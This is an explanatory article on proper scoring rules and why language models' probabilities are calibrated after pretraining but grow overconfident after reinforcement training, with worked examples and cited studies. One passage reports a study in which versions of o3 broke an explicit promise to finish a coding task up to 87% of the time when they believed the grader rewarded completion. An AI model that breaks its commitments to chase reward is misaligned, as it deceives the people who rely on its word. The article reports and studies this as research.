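# What language-model calibration shows about paying for truthful probability reports

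## What it means to pay for a truthful probability

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a reported probability after the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, the rule computes a score from that 70% and whether it rained. Some scoring rules are strictly proper, which means a forecaster gets her best expected score only by reporting exactly the probability she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to 1952 and credit atmospheric scientists with much of the method for grading forecasts.

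Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from one of these rules. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of a text by minimizing log loss, which is strictly proper. The resulting models tend to be well calibrated, so about 70% of the answers to which they give a probability of 70% are right. Developers then train the models further, much of it by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, and the models often become less calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models on four datasets and found reliable calibration only in models that had no further training and answered in a word or a sentence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes models that become far too confident in their wrong answers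 after training that rewards correct answers.

Models gave calibrated probabilities when developers trained them with a proper scoring rule, and became less calibrated when developers changed the reward. This may not mean that getting truthful probabilities from a trained model is mostly a matter of choosing the right reward, because calibration and truthfulness are different properties, and a model in training is unlike a person paid to report a probability.

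### Scoring rules and properness

Let r be the reported probability of an event, and let y equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared miss:

Brier score = (r − y)²

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what happened:

log loss = −ln(r) if y = 1, and −ln(1 − r) if y = 0

Both are losses, so lower is better. A payment runs the other way, and flipping the sign of a loss turns it into one. (Much of the literature, Gneiting and Raftery included, writes every rule as a reward, which changes the signs and nothing else.)

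Suppose the reporter believes the event will happen with probability p. A scoring rule is strictly proper if her expected score, computed with p, is best at r = p and at no other report. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, mentions a rule that pays zero whatever happens. That rule is not strictly proper, because every report gives her the same expected score as the truthful one.

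Take an event with a true chance of 0.7, and a reporter who knows this. With probability 0.7 the event happens and her Brier score is (1 − r)²; with probability 0.3 it does not and her score is r². Her expected loss is

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)²

No report can remove the 0.21, which comes from the event's own uncertainty. The rest of her expected loss comes from reporting a number other than 0.7. The table gives the expected results of several reports under the two losses and a third payment.

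| Report r | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log loss (lower is better) | Expected payment equal to the probability placed on the outcome (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.632 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.70 |

The last column is probably the payment most people would think of first. The forecaster receives the probability she placed on whatever happened. Her expected payment is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r, which is highest at r = 1. On average, she earns 0.58 by telling the truth and 0.70 by claiming a certainty she does not have. Neyman gives an example with three kinds of weather, in which an honest forecast of 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain earns an average of 0.54 and a forecast of certain sun earns 0.70. If the payment is instead the logarithm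 of the same probability, she maximizes her expected payment by telling the truth. With three or more possible outcomes, the logarithmic rule is, up to constants, the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. With just two outcomes, the Brier score also depends solely on that probability, because the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other.

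The expected penalty for a false report depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, reporting r when the probability is p adds (r − p)² to the expected penalty, so a report that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 and one that is off by 0.01 adds 0.0001. Log loss is much harsher at the extremes, and its penalty is infinite if an event reported as impossible happens.

The mathematician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that, under any strictly proper rule, an honest reporter's expected payment is a strictly convex function of her belief, so its graph curves upward like a bowl. For the Brier payment the curve is −p(1 − p), which is 0 at either end and −0.25 in the middle. If she believes p but reports r, her expected payment is the height at p of the tangent to the curve at r. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at r, so any report other than her true belief lowers her expected payment.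 For example, suppose she believes 0.7 and reports 0.6. The curve's height at 0.6 is −0.24 and its slope is 0.2, so the tangent reaches −0.22 at 0.7, which is the table's figure with its sign flipped.

A strictly proper payment stays strictly proper if you multiply it by a positive constant or add any constant to it. But meteorologists often rescale a forecaster's average score against that of a reference forecast to get a skill score, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper. Rescaling this way makes the scale of the payment depend on the outcomes, which can give the forecaster a reason to hedge.

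### Calibrated reports and truthful reports

Calibration is how closely reported probabilities match observed frequencies over many reports. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every p, the predictions it makes with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. If such a model makes a hundred predictions with confidence 0.8, about eighty should be right.

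Nobody can check this at every value of p with a finite number of answers. Researchers instead sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Here is the calculation for 100 invented answers:

| Confidence group | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
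|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 0.55 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 70–80% | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.09. Most of it comes from the top group, where the answers have 95% confidence but only 80% of them are right. The ECE depends on where the group boundaries are set, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) complain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that researchers rarely justify that choice. They also checked the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

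A report is truthful if it matches what the reporter believes, whether or not that belief is accurate. Reports can be truthful without being calibrated, and vice versa.

Suppose that half of all days have a 90% chance of rain and the other half a 10% chance, and that a forecaster can tell which is which but reports 50% every day. It rains on half the days, so she is perfectly calibrated and her ECE is zero, even though she never reports what she believes. Strictly proper rules give her a worse expected score than she would get by reporting her beliefs. Her expected Brier score, for example, is 0.25 instead of 0.09. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports ECE but does not use it to decide which method is better, because a predictor that always gives the base rate can score zero.

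A second forecaster is honest but overconfident. He believes and reports 90% on questions where he is right 70% of the time, so his ECE is 0.20. Given his beliefs, he should expect a Brier score of 0.09, but he averages 0.25. Reporting 70% would have lowered his average to 0.21, but a strictly proper payment gives him no reason to report a probability he does not believe. Feedback may improve his calibration by changing his beliefs, which he already reports honestly.

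An outsider can measure calibration from a record of reports and outcomes. Measuring truthfulness also requires independent access to the reporter's belief, and it is far from obvious what would count as such access for a language model.

### Where a language model's probabilities come from

Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the log loss on the token that actually follows determines how the model's parameters change. The result is a base model. Supervised fine-tuning also uses log loss, but on examples of the responses developers want. Preference training uses human judgments of which response is better, through either reinforcement learning or a direct method such as DPO (direct preference optimization). Training with correctness rewards replaces those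 judgments with problems that have checkable answers, and each attempt earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Reinforcement learning here usually means a policy gradient, a method that samples outputs and makes those with above-average reward more likely. GRPO, a common variant, compares several attempts at the same question, and its standard form divides the rewards by their spread.

The developers of OLMo-2 released their whole training pipeline, so outsiders can test the model after each stage. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports the distance between the distribution a model should sample from and the one it actually produces, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after training on correctness rewards. Sampling from a specified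 distribution is a different task from answering questions with the right confidence. Still, the drift starts at supervised fine-tuning, which uses a strictly proper loss, so whether a loss is proper does not by itself determine whether training preserves probabilities. Log loss pulls a model towards the text it trains on, and a collection of model answers is an unusual kind of text. The chat format may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) raises this possibility because earlier work had tested the further-trained models only in that format.

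"The model's probability" can mean two things. The answer probability is what the model's output distribution assigns to an answer. For a specific string of tokens, it is the product of the token probabilities. In free text the same answer can take many forms, so Nakkiran and colleagues sample many responses, group those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris") and use the largest group's share of the responses as the probability. Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes out as text, such as "80%". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can be well calibrated in one and badly in the other.

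The rewards differ too, because pretraining scores the probabilities a model assigns to tokens. When "80%" appears in a training document, log loss measures how well the model predicted that the writer would put "80%" there. The loss on that token doesn't depend on whether the writer's claim came true.

A correctness reward also ignores any confidence the model states, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out. The paper names a strictly proper rule on the stated number, typically the Brier score, as the standard remedy. A correctness reward does, however, affect how often the model gives each answer. Suppose a question has two candidate answers, with chances of 0.7 and 0.3 of being right, and the model gives the likelier one with probability r. The expected reward is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r). This is the improper payment from the last column of the table of reports, and the best r is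 again 1. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that maximizing expected reward can leave a model with much of its probability on a single output.

### A payee who maximizes and a model that training shapes

Proper payments provably buy true answers in one kind of interactive proof. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover who may be lying. Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, assumed instead that the prover only wants the largest expected payment. Their leading example is a counting problem. A logical formula has n true-or-false variables, and the verifier wants to know how many of the 2ⁿ possible settings satisfy it, but the count would take far too long to carry out or check. The prover names a number. The verifier then picks one setting at random, tests it against the formula, which is easy, and treats the prover's number divided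 by 2ⁿ as the forecast probability that the setting passes. The payment is 2 minus twice the Brier score. Since the chance that a random setting passes is exactly the true count divided by 2ⁿ, the prover earns most in expectation by naming the true count. Musatov and Potapov (2023), in *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs*, describe the idea as a client paying a cloud server so that the right answer is the most profitable one.

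The verifier never confirms the count, and Azar and Micali state that correctness depends on the prover's computing power and rationality. It depends heavily on rationality, because overstating the count by one lowers the prover's expected payment by only 2/4ⁿ, or about two trillionths for twenty variables. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, point out that a prover with so little to lose may "get lazy" and return a default answer. They study protocols with several provers in which a wrong final answer must cost a substantial amount.

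Unlike a paid forecaster, a language model need not be offered anything during training. It produces outputs, a program computes rewards, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. The resulting system could work out what earns reward and do it, or it could equally have a set of habits that happened to be rewarded.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, accept that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward at all, and then measure how much some models' behaviour depends on what they believe is rewarded. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and fine-tuned copies of each on one of two sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership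 prefers honesty. In the second, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. A late version of the model broke an explicit promise in order to finish a coding task 87% of the time after the first set and 9% after the second. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Reinforcement learning can therefore apparently make a model somewhat more like the payee in the theory, who acts to earn the payment. It is unclear how much this result, which concerns promises in coding tasks, carries over to reports of probability.

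Gneiting and Raftery describe two uses of proper scoring rules. One is elicitation, which gives people a reason to state their beliefs honestly. The other is estimation, in which a statistician fits a model to data by choosing the parameters with the best average score. Fitting by log loss, usually called maximum likelihood, is a special case. Pretraining is estimation. The four main readings of the calibration pattern differ on whether pretraining, or anything that comes after it, is also elicitation, though some of the readings are compatible with one another.

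Language-model calibration can be interpreted in four ways. The most direct interpretation is that models report what their training rewards, so a proper reward produces truthful probabilities and an improper one eliminates them. A second, deflationary interpretation is that base models are calibrated because of statistical fitting, and there is no reporter who could have lied. A third is that the training algorithm can distort the effect of a proper reward on the parameters, so a failure is not necessarily evidence against the reward itself. The fourth is that proper rewards can produce calibrated reports, but this does not make the reports truthful.

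## Why training on log loss gives calibrated predictions

A short argument suggests that training on log loss must produce calibrated models. Suppose that, after a given stretch of text, each possible next token follows with some true frequency. Call these frequencies P and the model's probabilities Q. The model's expected log loss is the sum of two parts:

expected log loss = entropy of P + KL(P, Q)

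The entropy of P measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. KL(P, Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the amount a forecaster adds to her expected log loss by reporting Q when the truth is P. It is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. A model therefore reaches the lowest possible loss by giving every token its true frequency, which also makes it calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives this argument, assuming the training data are representative of the task.

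However, no real model reaches the minimum loss, because it would need the exact frequency of every continuation of every text. Training adjusts a fixed number of parameters and stops at some higher loss. The argument applies only to models at the minimum, so real models could be overconfident, underconfident or neither.

### A lower loss with worse calibration

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple case in which minimizing log loss makes calibration worse. Every data point has a position x and a label, 0 or 1. Half the points have label 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have label 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. So a point to the left of −1 always has label 0, a point to the right of 1 always has label 1, and a point in the middle is equally likely to have either label.

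Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of label 1. The curve with the lowest log loss climbs gradually through the middle region. At x = 0.9 it gives a probability of about 79%, but the true probability is 50%.

| Predictor | Expected log loss | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every point | 0.69 | Yes |
| Best S-shaped curve | 0.42 | No |
| True probabilities | 0.35 | Yes |

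Logistic regression can also produce the flat predictor in the top row, but minimizing log loss yields the miscalibrated curve because it tells the points apart much better. Log loss is still strictly proper here, and 50% would still be the best prediction at x = 0.9. But changing the logistic regression's prediction at 0.9 would also change its predictions everywhere else. Błasiok and colleagues note that the user guide to scikit-learn, a popular software library, nevertheless states that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it optimizes log loss.

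### When no simple adjustment helps

Someone who looked only at the curve's outputs and the labels could lower its loss by replacing every 79% with 50%. Błasiok and colleagues turn this observation into a general test. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule that changes each output based on that output alone can lower its expected loss. This holds for any strictly proper loss.

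Among all the cases in which the predictor gives v, the event happens in some fraction w. If w equals v, properness means that v has the lowest expected loss, so replacing it cannot help. If w differs from v, replacing v with w lowers the loss. This proof does not depend on how close the predictor is to the best possible one, which is why the forecaster who reports 50% every day can be perfectly calibrated.

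For example, suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 70% on many questions and is right on 60% of them. Its average log loss on these questions is

−0.6 ln(0.7) − 0.4 ln(0.3) = 0.6956

If it gave 60% instead, the loss would be

−0.6 ln(0.6) − 0.4 ln(0.4) = 0.6730

The change lowers the loss by 0.0226 per question. Even giving 50% every time would have produced a slightly lower loss than giving 70%, at 0.6931. Moving only to 65% achieves about three-quarters of the full reduction. But the reduction shrinks quickly as the gap between the stated probability and the model's accuracy closes, just as it does under the Brier score. If the model were right 69% of the time, correcting its 70% would lower the loss by only about 0.0002. Training on log loss therefore pushes strongly against large miscalibration but hardly at all against small miscalibration.

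A neural network could not carry out every conceivable replacement rule, some of which jump wildly between neighbouring probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only smooth rules, in which the size of the correction changes no faster than the prediction itself. They also use a smooth measure of calibration error, which looks for a pattern in the predictor's misses that varies gently with its predictions. For the Brier score, they prove that

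(smooth calibration error)² ≤ largest possible saving ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

For example, if no smooth correction can reduce the loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Similar bounds hold for log loss when the corrections are applied to the log-odds, ln(v/(1 − v)), which a network computes and then converts into the probability v.

A model is locally loss-optimal for a set of adjustments if none of them lowers its expected loss. Logistic regression can fail this test because it cannot reshape its fitted curve. A deep network can do so with a few extra layers, or by using its existing layers a little differently. If a smooth correction would noticeably lower the loss, training has probably found it already, or else the developers would have added a layer that let training find it. Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized training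 procedure, which minimizes the Brier score plus a penalty of λ for each unit of complexity. If any smooth correction adds at most one unit of complexity, the resulting smooth calibration error is at most √λ, because the procedure would already have made any correction that lowered the Brier score by more than λ. They offer the idea as a plausible conjecture for the training methods that developers actually use.

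Calibration depends on a model's loss on new data. Older image classifiers were trained repeatedly on small datasets until they had nearly memorized them, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images, and many became overconfident. Language models train on enormous collections, often reading each text only once, so a correction that would lower their loss on new text would usually have lowered it in training too. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models monitor the loss on held-out data and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often kept training to improve accuracy even as that loss rose. This explanation doesn't require a model to want a low loss, so it leaves open whether pretraining is a payment in any interesting sense.

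### The slope of the loss is the calibration gap

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering a single adjustment to a model's probabilities. The paper treats a base model as a probability distribution over a finite set of plausible strings, such as documents. For a given threshold, A is the set of strings whose probability under the model is above that threshold. The total probability that the model gives to A is a, and the share of real text that belongs to A is b. The calibration gap is the difference between a and b.

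Now multiply the probability of every string in A by a factor s, leave the other strings alone, and divide everything by the new total so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. The new total is 1 − a + sa. A real text from A gains a factor of s, and every text pays for the division, so the expected log loss becomes

loss(s) = loss(1) − b ln(s) + ln(1 − a + sa)

Its derivative with respect to s is

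−b/s + a/(1 − a + sa)

which equals a − b at s = 1. The slope of the loss at the model's current position is therefore exactly the calibration gap, up to its sign. If the gap is not zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, and the model was not at a local minimum. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.6, the slope is 0.1, and the loss is lowest at s = 9/14, or about 0.64. That value takes the model's 70% to exactly 60% and saves the same 0.0226 as before.

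Kalai and colleagues use this result to explain why base models make things up. They set the threshold at one divided by the number of possible erroneous strings, and consider a test in which half the strings are valid and half are random errors. A model's probabilities can serve as a classifier for this test: strings above the threshold count as valid. They prove that

error rate of the model's own output ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (number of valid strings ÷ number of erroneous strings) − calibration gap

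An obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that was not trained on it has no basis for distinguishing the right date from the 364 wrong ones. If the model is calibrated, it has to spread its probability over dates, and it will often output a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always replying "I don't know", but it would then fit the text poorly and have a large calibration gap.

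The gap at one threshold is a weak measure of calibration. A model that gives every string the same probability has no strings above the threshold, so its gap is zero even though it has learned nothing. Errors can also cancel. Suppose the strings above the threshold are of two kinds, to which the model gives 40% and 30%, while their true shares are 30% and 40%. Both totals are 70%, so the gap is again zero. The ECE is a stricter test because it checks many levels of confidence. Kalai and colleagues' gap also measures how often strings occur, not answers, and the same answer can be written as many different strings.

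### Answers that fit in one token

Multiple-choice questions avoid this last difficulty, since the whole answer is a letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of these questions. They labelled each option with a letter and checked how often the letters given a particular probability were right. The largest models were well calibrated, even on hard logic questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also when the prompt contained a few solved examples.

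Calibration depended heavily on the question format. The models had to see the options before choosing, because otherwise "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability of the same answer. Kadavath and colleagues also replaced the last option with "none of the above". This lowered accuracy considerably and made calibration much worse, since even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. Giving the model twenty solved examples did not fix the problem. To use "none of the above" correctly, a model must judge whether each of the other options is right instead of only comparing them.

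They then asked the models directly whether a proposed answer was true or false. On answers taken from the multiple-choice sets, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. It had more difficulty judging its own answers. Without solved examples, it typically gave them about a 50% chance of being true, whether or not they were. Its judgments became reasonably calibrated when it was given examples.

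By 2022 there was good evidence that base models were calibrated when a single token gave the answer. Local loss optimality would roughly predict this, because log loss depends directly on the probability of that token. It was much less clear why a model should be calibrated about the meaning of a whole sentence, since pretraining never scores meaning.

### From tokens to meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues measured a model's confidence in a meaning by drawing 50 responses to each question and taking the share in the largest group with the same meaning. A second language model grouped the answers that were in words. The tested model counts as right if the largest group has the correct answer.

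Suppose the largest group holds 70% of the responses on some set of questions, but the model's top answer is right on only 60% of those questions. The model could lower its log loss by multiplying the probability of every string in that group by 9/14 and then renormalizing. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, in general, a model is perfectly calibrated about its top answers exactly when no such rescaling, with a factor that depends on the size of the largest group, would lower its log loss.

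The adjustment applies to whole answers, but a language model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to change its first token, at a point where it may not have settled on a phrasing. Here is an invented case in which the model begins its answer in one of three ways, and gives "Paris" answers a total probability of 0.7:

| First token | Probability | Chance that the answer will be Paris | Probability after the adjustment |
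|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| "It's" | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| "Lyon" | 0.10 | 0.0 | 0.13 |

After the adjustment, the total for "Paris" is 0.6, as it should be. The probability of "It's" rises slightly, even though most answers that begin this way end in Paris. The chance of Paris at the next token then falls from 0.60 to 0.49, which offsets the increase. Calculating these numbers requires the third column, so the model needs some internal estimate of how its answer will end.

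Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such estimates are available at each point in the answer, a small circuit added to the model can compute the adjusted probabilities. They have not proved that training would find this circuit. They also assume, with only partial support, that pretraining makes every easily learned improvement. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for all but a limited number of network sizes, the network with the lowest possible loss for its size is nearly calibrated, even within every sizeable subgroup that a much smaller network could pick out. If it were not, a slightly larger network could correct the error and have a noticeably lower loss, and the loss can drop noticeably only so many times before it reaches zero. The theorem does not cover whether the usual training algorithm finds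 such a network.

The full argument is therefore a conjecture, but it can be tested. It implies that a base model should be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes anything. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues collected answers to school mathematics problems from five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they then trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that leaves the original parameters unchanged, to produce the model's own final answers, right or wrong, immediately from the question. The more closely the adapter matched those answers, the better calibrated the original model tended to be. The correlation covers fifteen combinations of model and answer style on one dataset, so it supports the explanation but does not prove it.

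Base models were well calibrated on short answers in nearly every test, from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, on trivia, difficult factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Even models with under a billion parameters did very well. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions. This fits the explanation, since a weak model can be calibrated as long as its answers vary widely on the questions it gets wrong.

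Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that confidence in meanings is systematically miscalibrated. This appears to contradict the claim above, but the three models they tested were all instruction-tuned, so their result concerns what happens after further training. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes base models as "somewhat well-calibrated" on both tokens and meanings, which is a somewhat more cautious claim than Nakkiran and colleagues make.

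A more serious limit is that log loss rewards matching the text, which may be wrong. If most writers repeat a misconception, a model that fits their writing closely will give it a high probability. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect their explanation to fail on TruthfulQA, where the questions are not representative of the training text. Kadavath and colleagues got good results on the same questions by using a format in which the true answer was among the options shown. The explanation also covers only the probability of the model's top answer. Calibrating every possible answer at once would take so many separate adjustments that no model could be expected to learn them all.

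### Why reasoning breaks the calibration of base models

Base models are calibrated on mathematics problems when they answer at once, but not when they reason step by step (chain-of-thought) before answering the same problems. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the models were underconfident when they reasoned this way, although one might expect long reasoning to make a model overconfident. On the school problems, the most common answer among the 50 samples was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the other answers.

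Suppose 30 of the 50 samples reach the right answer and the other 20 contain various slips. The model's confidence is 60%, but its most common answer is right nearly every time. By the earlier reasoning, it should raise the probability of that answer. If the answer were always right, going from 60% to 100% would reduce log loss by 0.51 per question, more than twenty times the reduction in the example of 70% and 60%. Pretraining does not achieve this much larger reduction, apparently because the model cannot tell in advance which answer its reasoning will reach. To favour the right answer from the first token, it would have to solve the problem before working it out. Whether the model learns a correction therefore depends on how easily it can do so, and a large potential reduction in loss does not guarantee that it will.

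### Long texts drift away from their log loss

The same difficulty appears when a base model writes at length. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities measures how uncertain it is at each step. If the model matched human text perfectly, its average entropy while writing would equal its average log loss on human text. In that sense, its uncertainty would be calibrated over the whole text.

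*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that language models' log loss on real text did not match the entropy of the text they generated. Expressed as an effective number of plausible next words, the figure for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was 23.7 on real text but 61.2 in its own long generations. The two figures start out close and separate as the text grows, so answers of a word or a sentence are largely unaffected.

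Log loss does little to limit this drift because it scores one token at a time, always after a human-written passage. When the model writes, each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next. A slightly odd word makes that context less familiar, which makes another odd word more likely. Braverman and colleagues prove that even a very small average error per token can, in the worst case, allow a large difference in entropy over a long text.

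Larger models have not solved the problem. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, had base models of up to about 70 billion parameters continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy rose above log loss in all three. Their fitted trends imply that making a model ten times larger reduces the error by only about a tenth on articles and stories, but by roughly half on programs. They suggest that the difference comes from rare words. Ordinary prose contains a great many words and ideas that appear only once in the training data, and adding data keeps introducing new ones. Code contains fewer, so a larger dataset covers more of them.

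Here too, an adjustment would lower the log loss and remove the drift. Braverman and colleagues show that it works by raising the probability of every complete text to the same suitably chosen power and then renormalizing. But renormalizing requires a sum over every text the model could write. Cao and colleagues prove that one could avoid this sum by predicting, for each candidate token, how much entropy the rest of the text would have. Their procedure needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every position, and they describe it as impractical.

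## What reinforcement training does to calibration

Most researchers who have compared language models before and after further training found more overconfidence afterwards. Some measured confidence by reading the answer probability from the model's output, some by estimating that probability from sampled answers, and others by asking the model to state its confidence. The same training can move these measures in different directions, so some studies appear to disagree only because they measured different things.

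### The GPT-4 plot

The best-known evidence is a pair of graphs in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. The graphs compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options A, B, C and D with how often those options were right. The ECE was 0.007 for the base model, which is close to perfect, and 0.074 for the model after further training.

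The graphs don't measure GPT-4's stated confidence, because nobody asked it for a percentage.

The graphs also include all four options for each question, which probably makes the error look smaller than it would for the top options alone. Suppose a model gives its top option 90%, splits the other 10% evenly, and the top option is correct 80% of the time. The gap for that option is 0.10. Each of the other three options gets 3.3% but is correct 6.7% of the time, a gap of 0.033. The average gap over all four options is 0.05, half the gap for the top option.

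OpenAI found that the two versions of GPT-4 did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions, so a loss of knowledge apparently does not explain why the further-trained version gave more extreme probabilities. It is harder to tell which part of the training was responsible, because it combined supervised examples, reinforcement learning from human preferences, and automatic graders for safety, and OpenAI withheld most of the details.

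### Repairing the probabilities with one number

Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2022 in an Anthropic model trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences to be more helpful and harmless. Its answer probabilities were badly miscalibrated. The team then adjusted them with a temperature, a single number T that makes a distribution flatter or sharper. They raised each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescaled the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three tests.

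With two options, this temperature divides the log-odds by 2.5:

| Probability before | Probability after, with T = 2.5 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 58% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 97% | 80% |
| 99.9% | 94% |

Adjusting the temperature T never changes which option ranks first, and one value of T was enough for all three tests. So preference training had apparently scaled up the log-odds by a roughly constant factor and kept the information about which answers were doubtful. Kadavath and colleagues mention a similar result in earlier tests of gender bias, where preference-trained models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature.

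They call this a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't repair. If a model gave 99% to every answer, right or wrong, a temperature of 2.5 would turn each 99% into 86%. The average might be closer to the share of answers that are right, but the probabilities still wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

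### Asking the model for a percentage

Chatbot users usually see only the model's text, so its stated confidence matters more to them than its answer probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared the two in five preference-trained models, using 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA. Token probabilities were unavailable for several models, so the team estimated the answer probability by drawing ten answers to each question and taking the share of the most common one. To measure stated confidence, they asked each model to give an answer and its probability of being right in a single reply. In another version, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the team used the guess with the highest stated probability.

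The ECE on the science questions was as follows:

| Model | Sampled answers | Stated confidence, one guess | Stated confidence, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Across the five models and three sets of questions, stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampled answers in 12 of 15 cases with one guess and in 14 of 15 with four. The researchers only changed the prompt and did not train the models for this. TruthfulQA remained difficult, with an ECE of 0.345 to 0.440 with one guess and about 0.2 at best with four.

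ECE can fall without the stated numbers becoming more informative. Asking for four guesses leads a model to give lower probabilities, which improves the ECE of any overconfident model even if the lower numbers are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues also report a Brier score after fitting a temperature, which removes much of any general overconfidence. When GPT-4 gave four guesses instead of one on the science questions, its ECE fell from 0.201 to 0.056, but this Brier score worsened from 0.165 to 0.185.

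Sampled answers also compare better with stated confidence on Brier score than on ECE. In four of the five models, sampled answers had a better Brier score on trivia than stated confidence with one guess. For Claude 1, sampled answers scored 0.117 and stated confidence 0.160, although stated confidence had the lower ECE. The comparison isn't entirely like for like, because the most common of ten sampled answers may be right more often than a single guess. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence had the better Brier score in all five models.

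Tian and colleagues could compare a model before and after further training only for Llama-2-70B, whose base version is public. They found that the chat version's answer probabilities were generally worse calibrated than the base version's. They did not test the base version's stated confidence, so their results do not show that preference training improved it. Stated confidence may have been mediocre both before and after training, and worsened less than the answer probabilities did.

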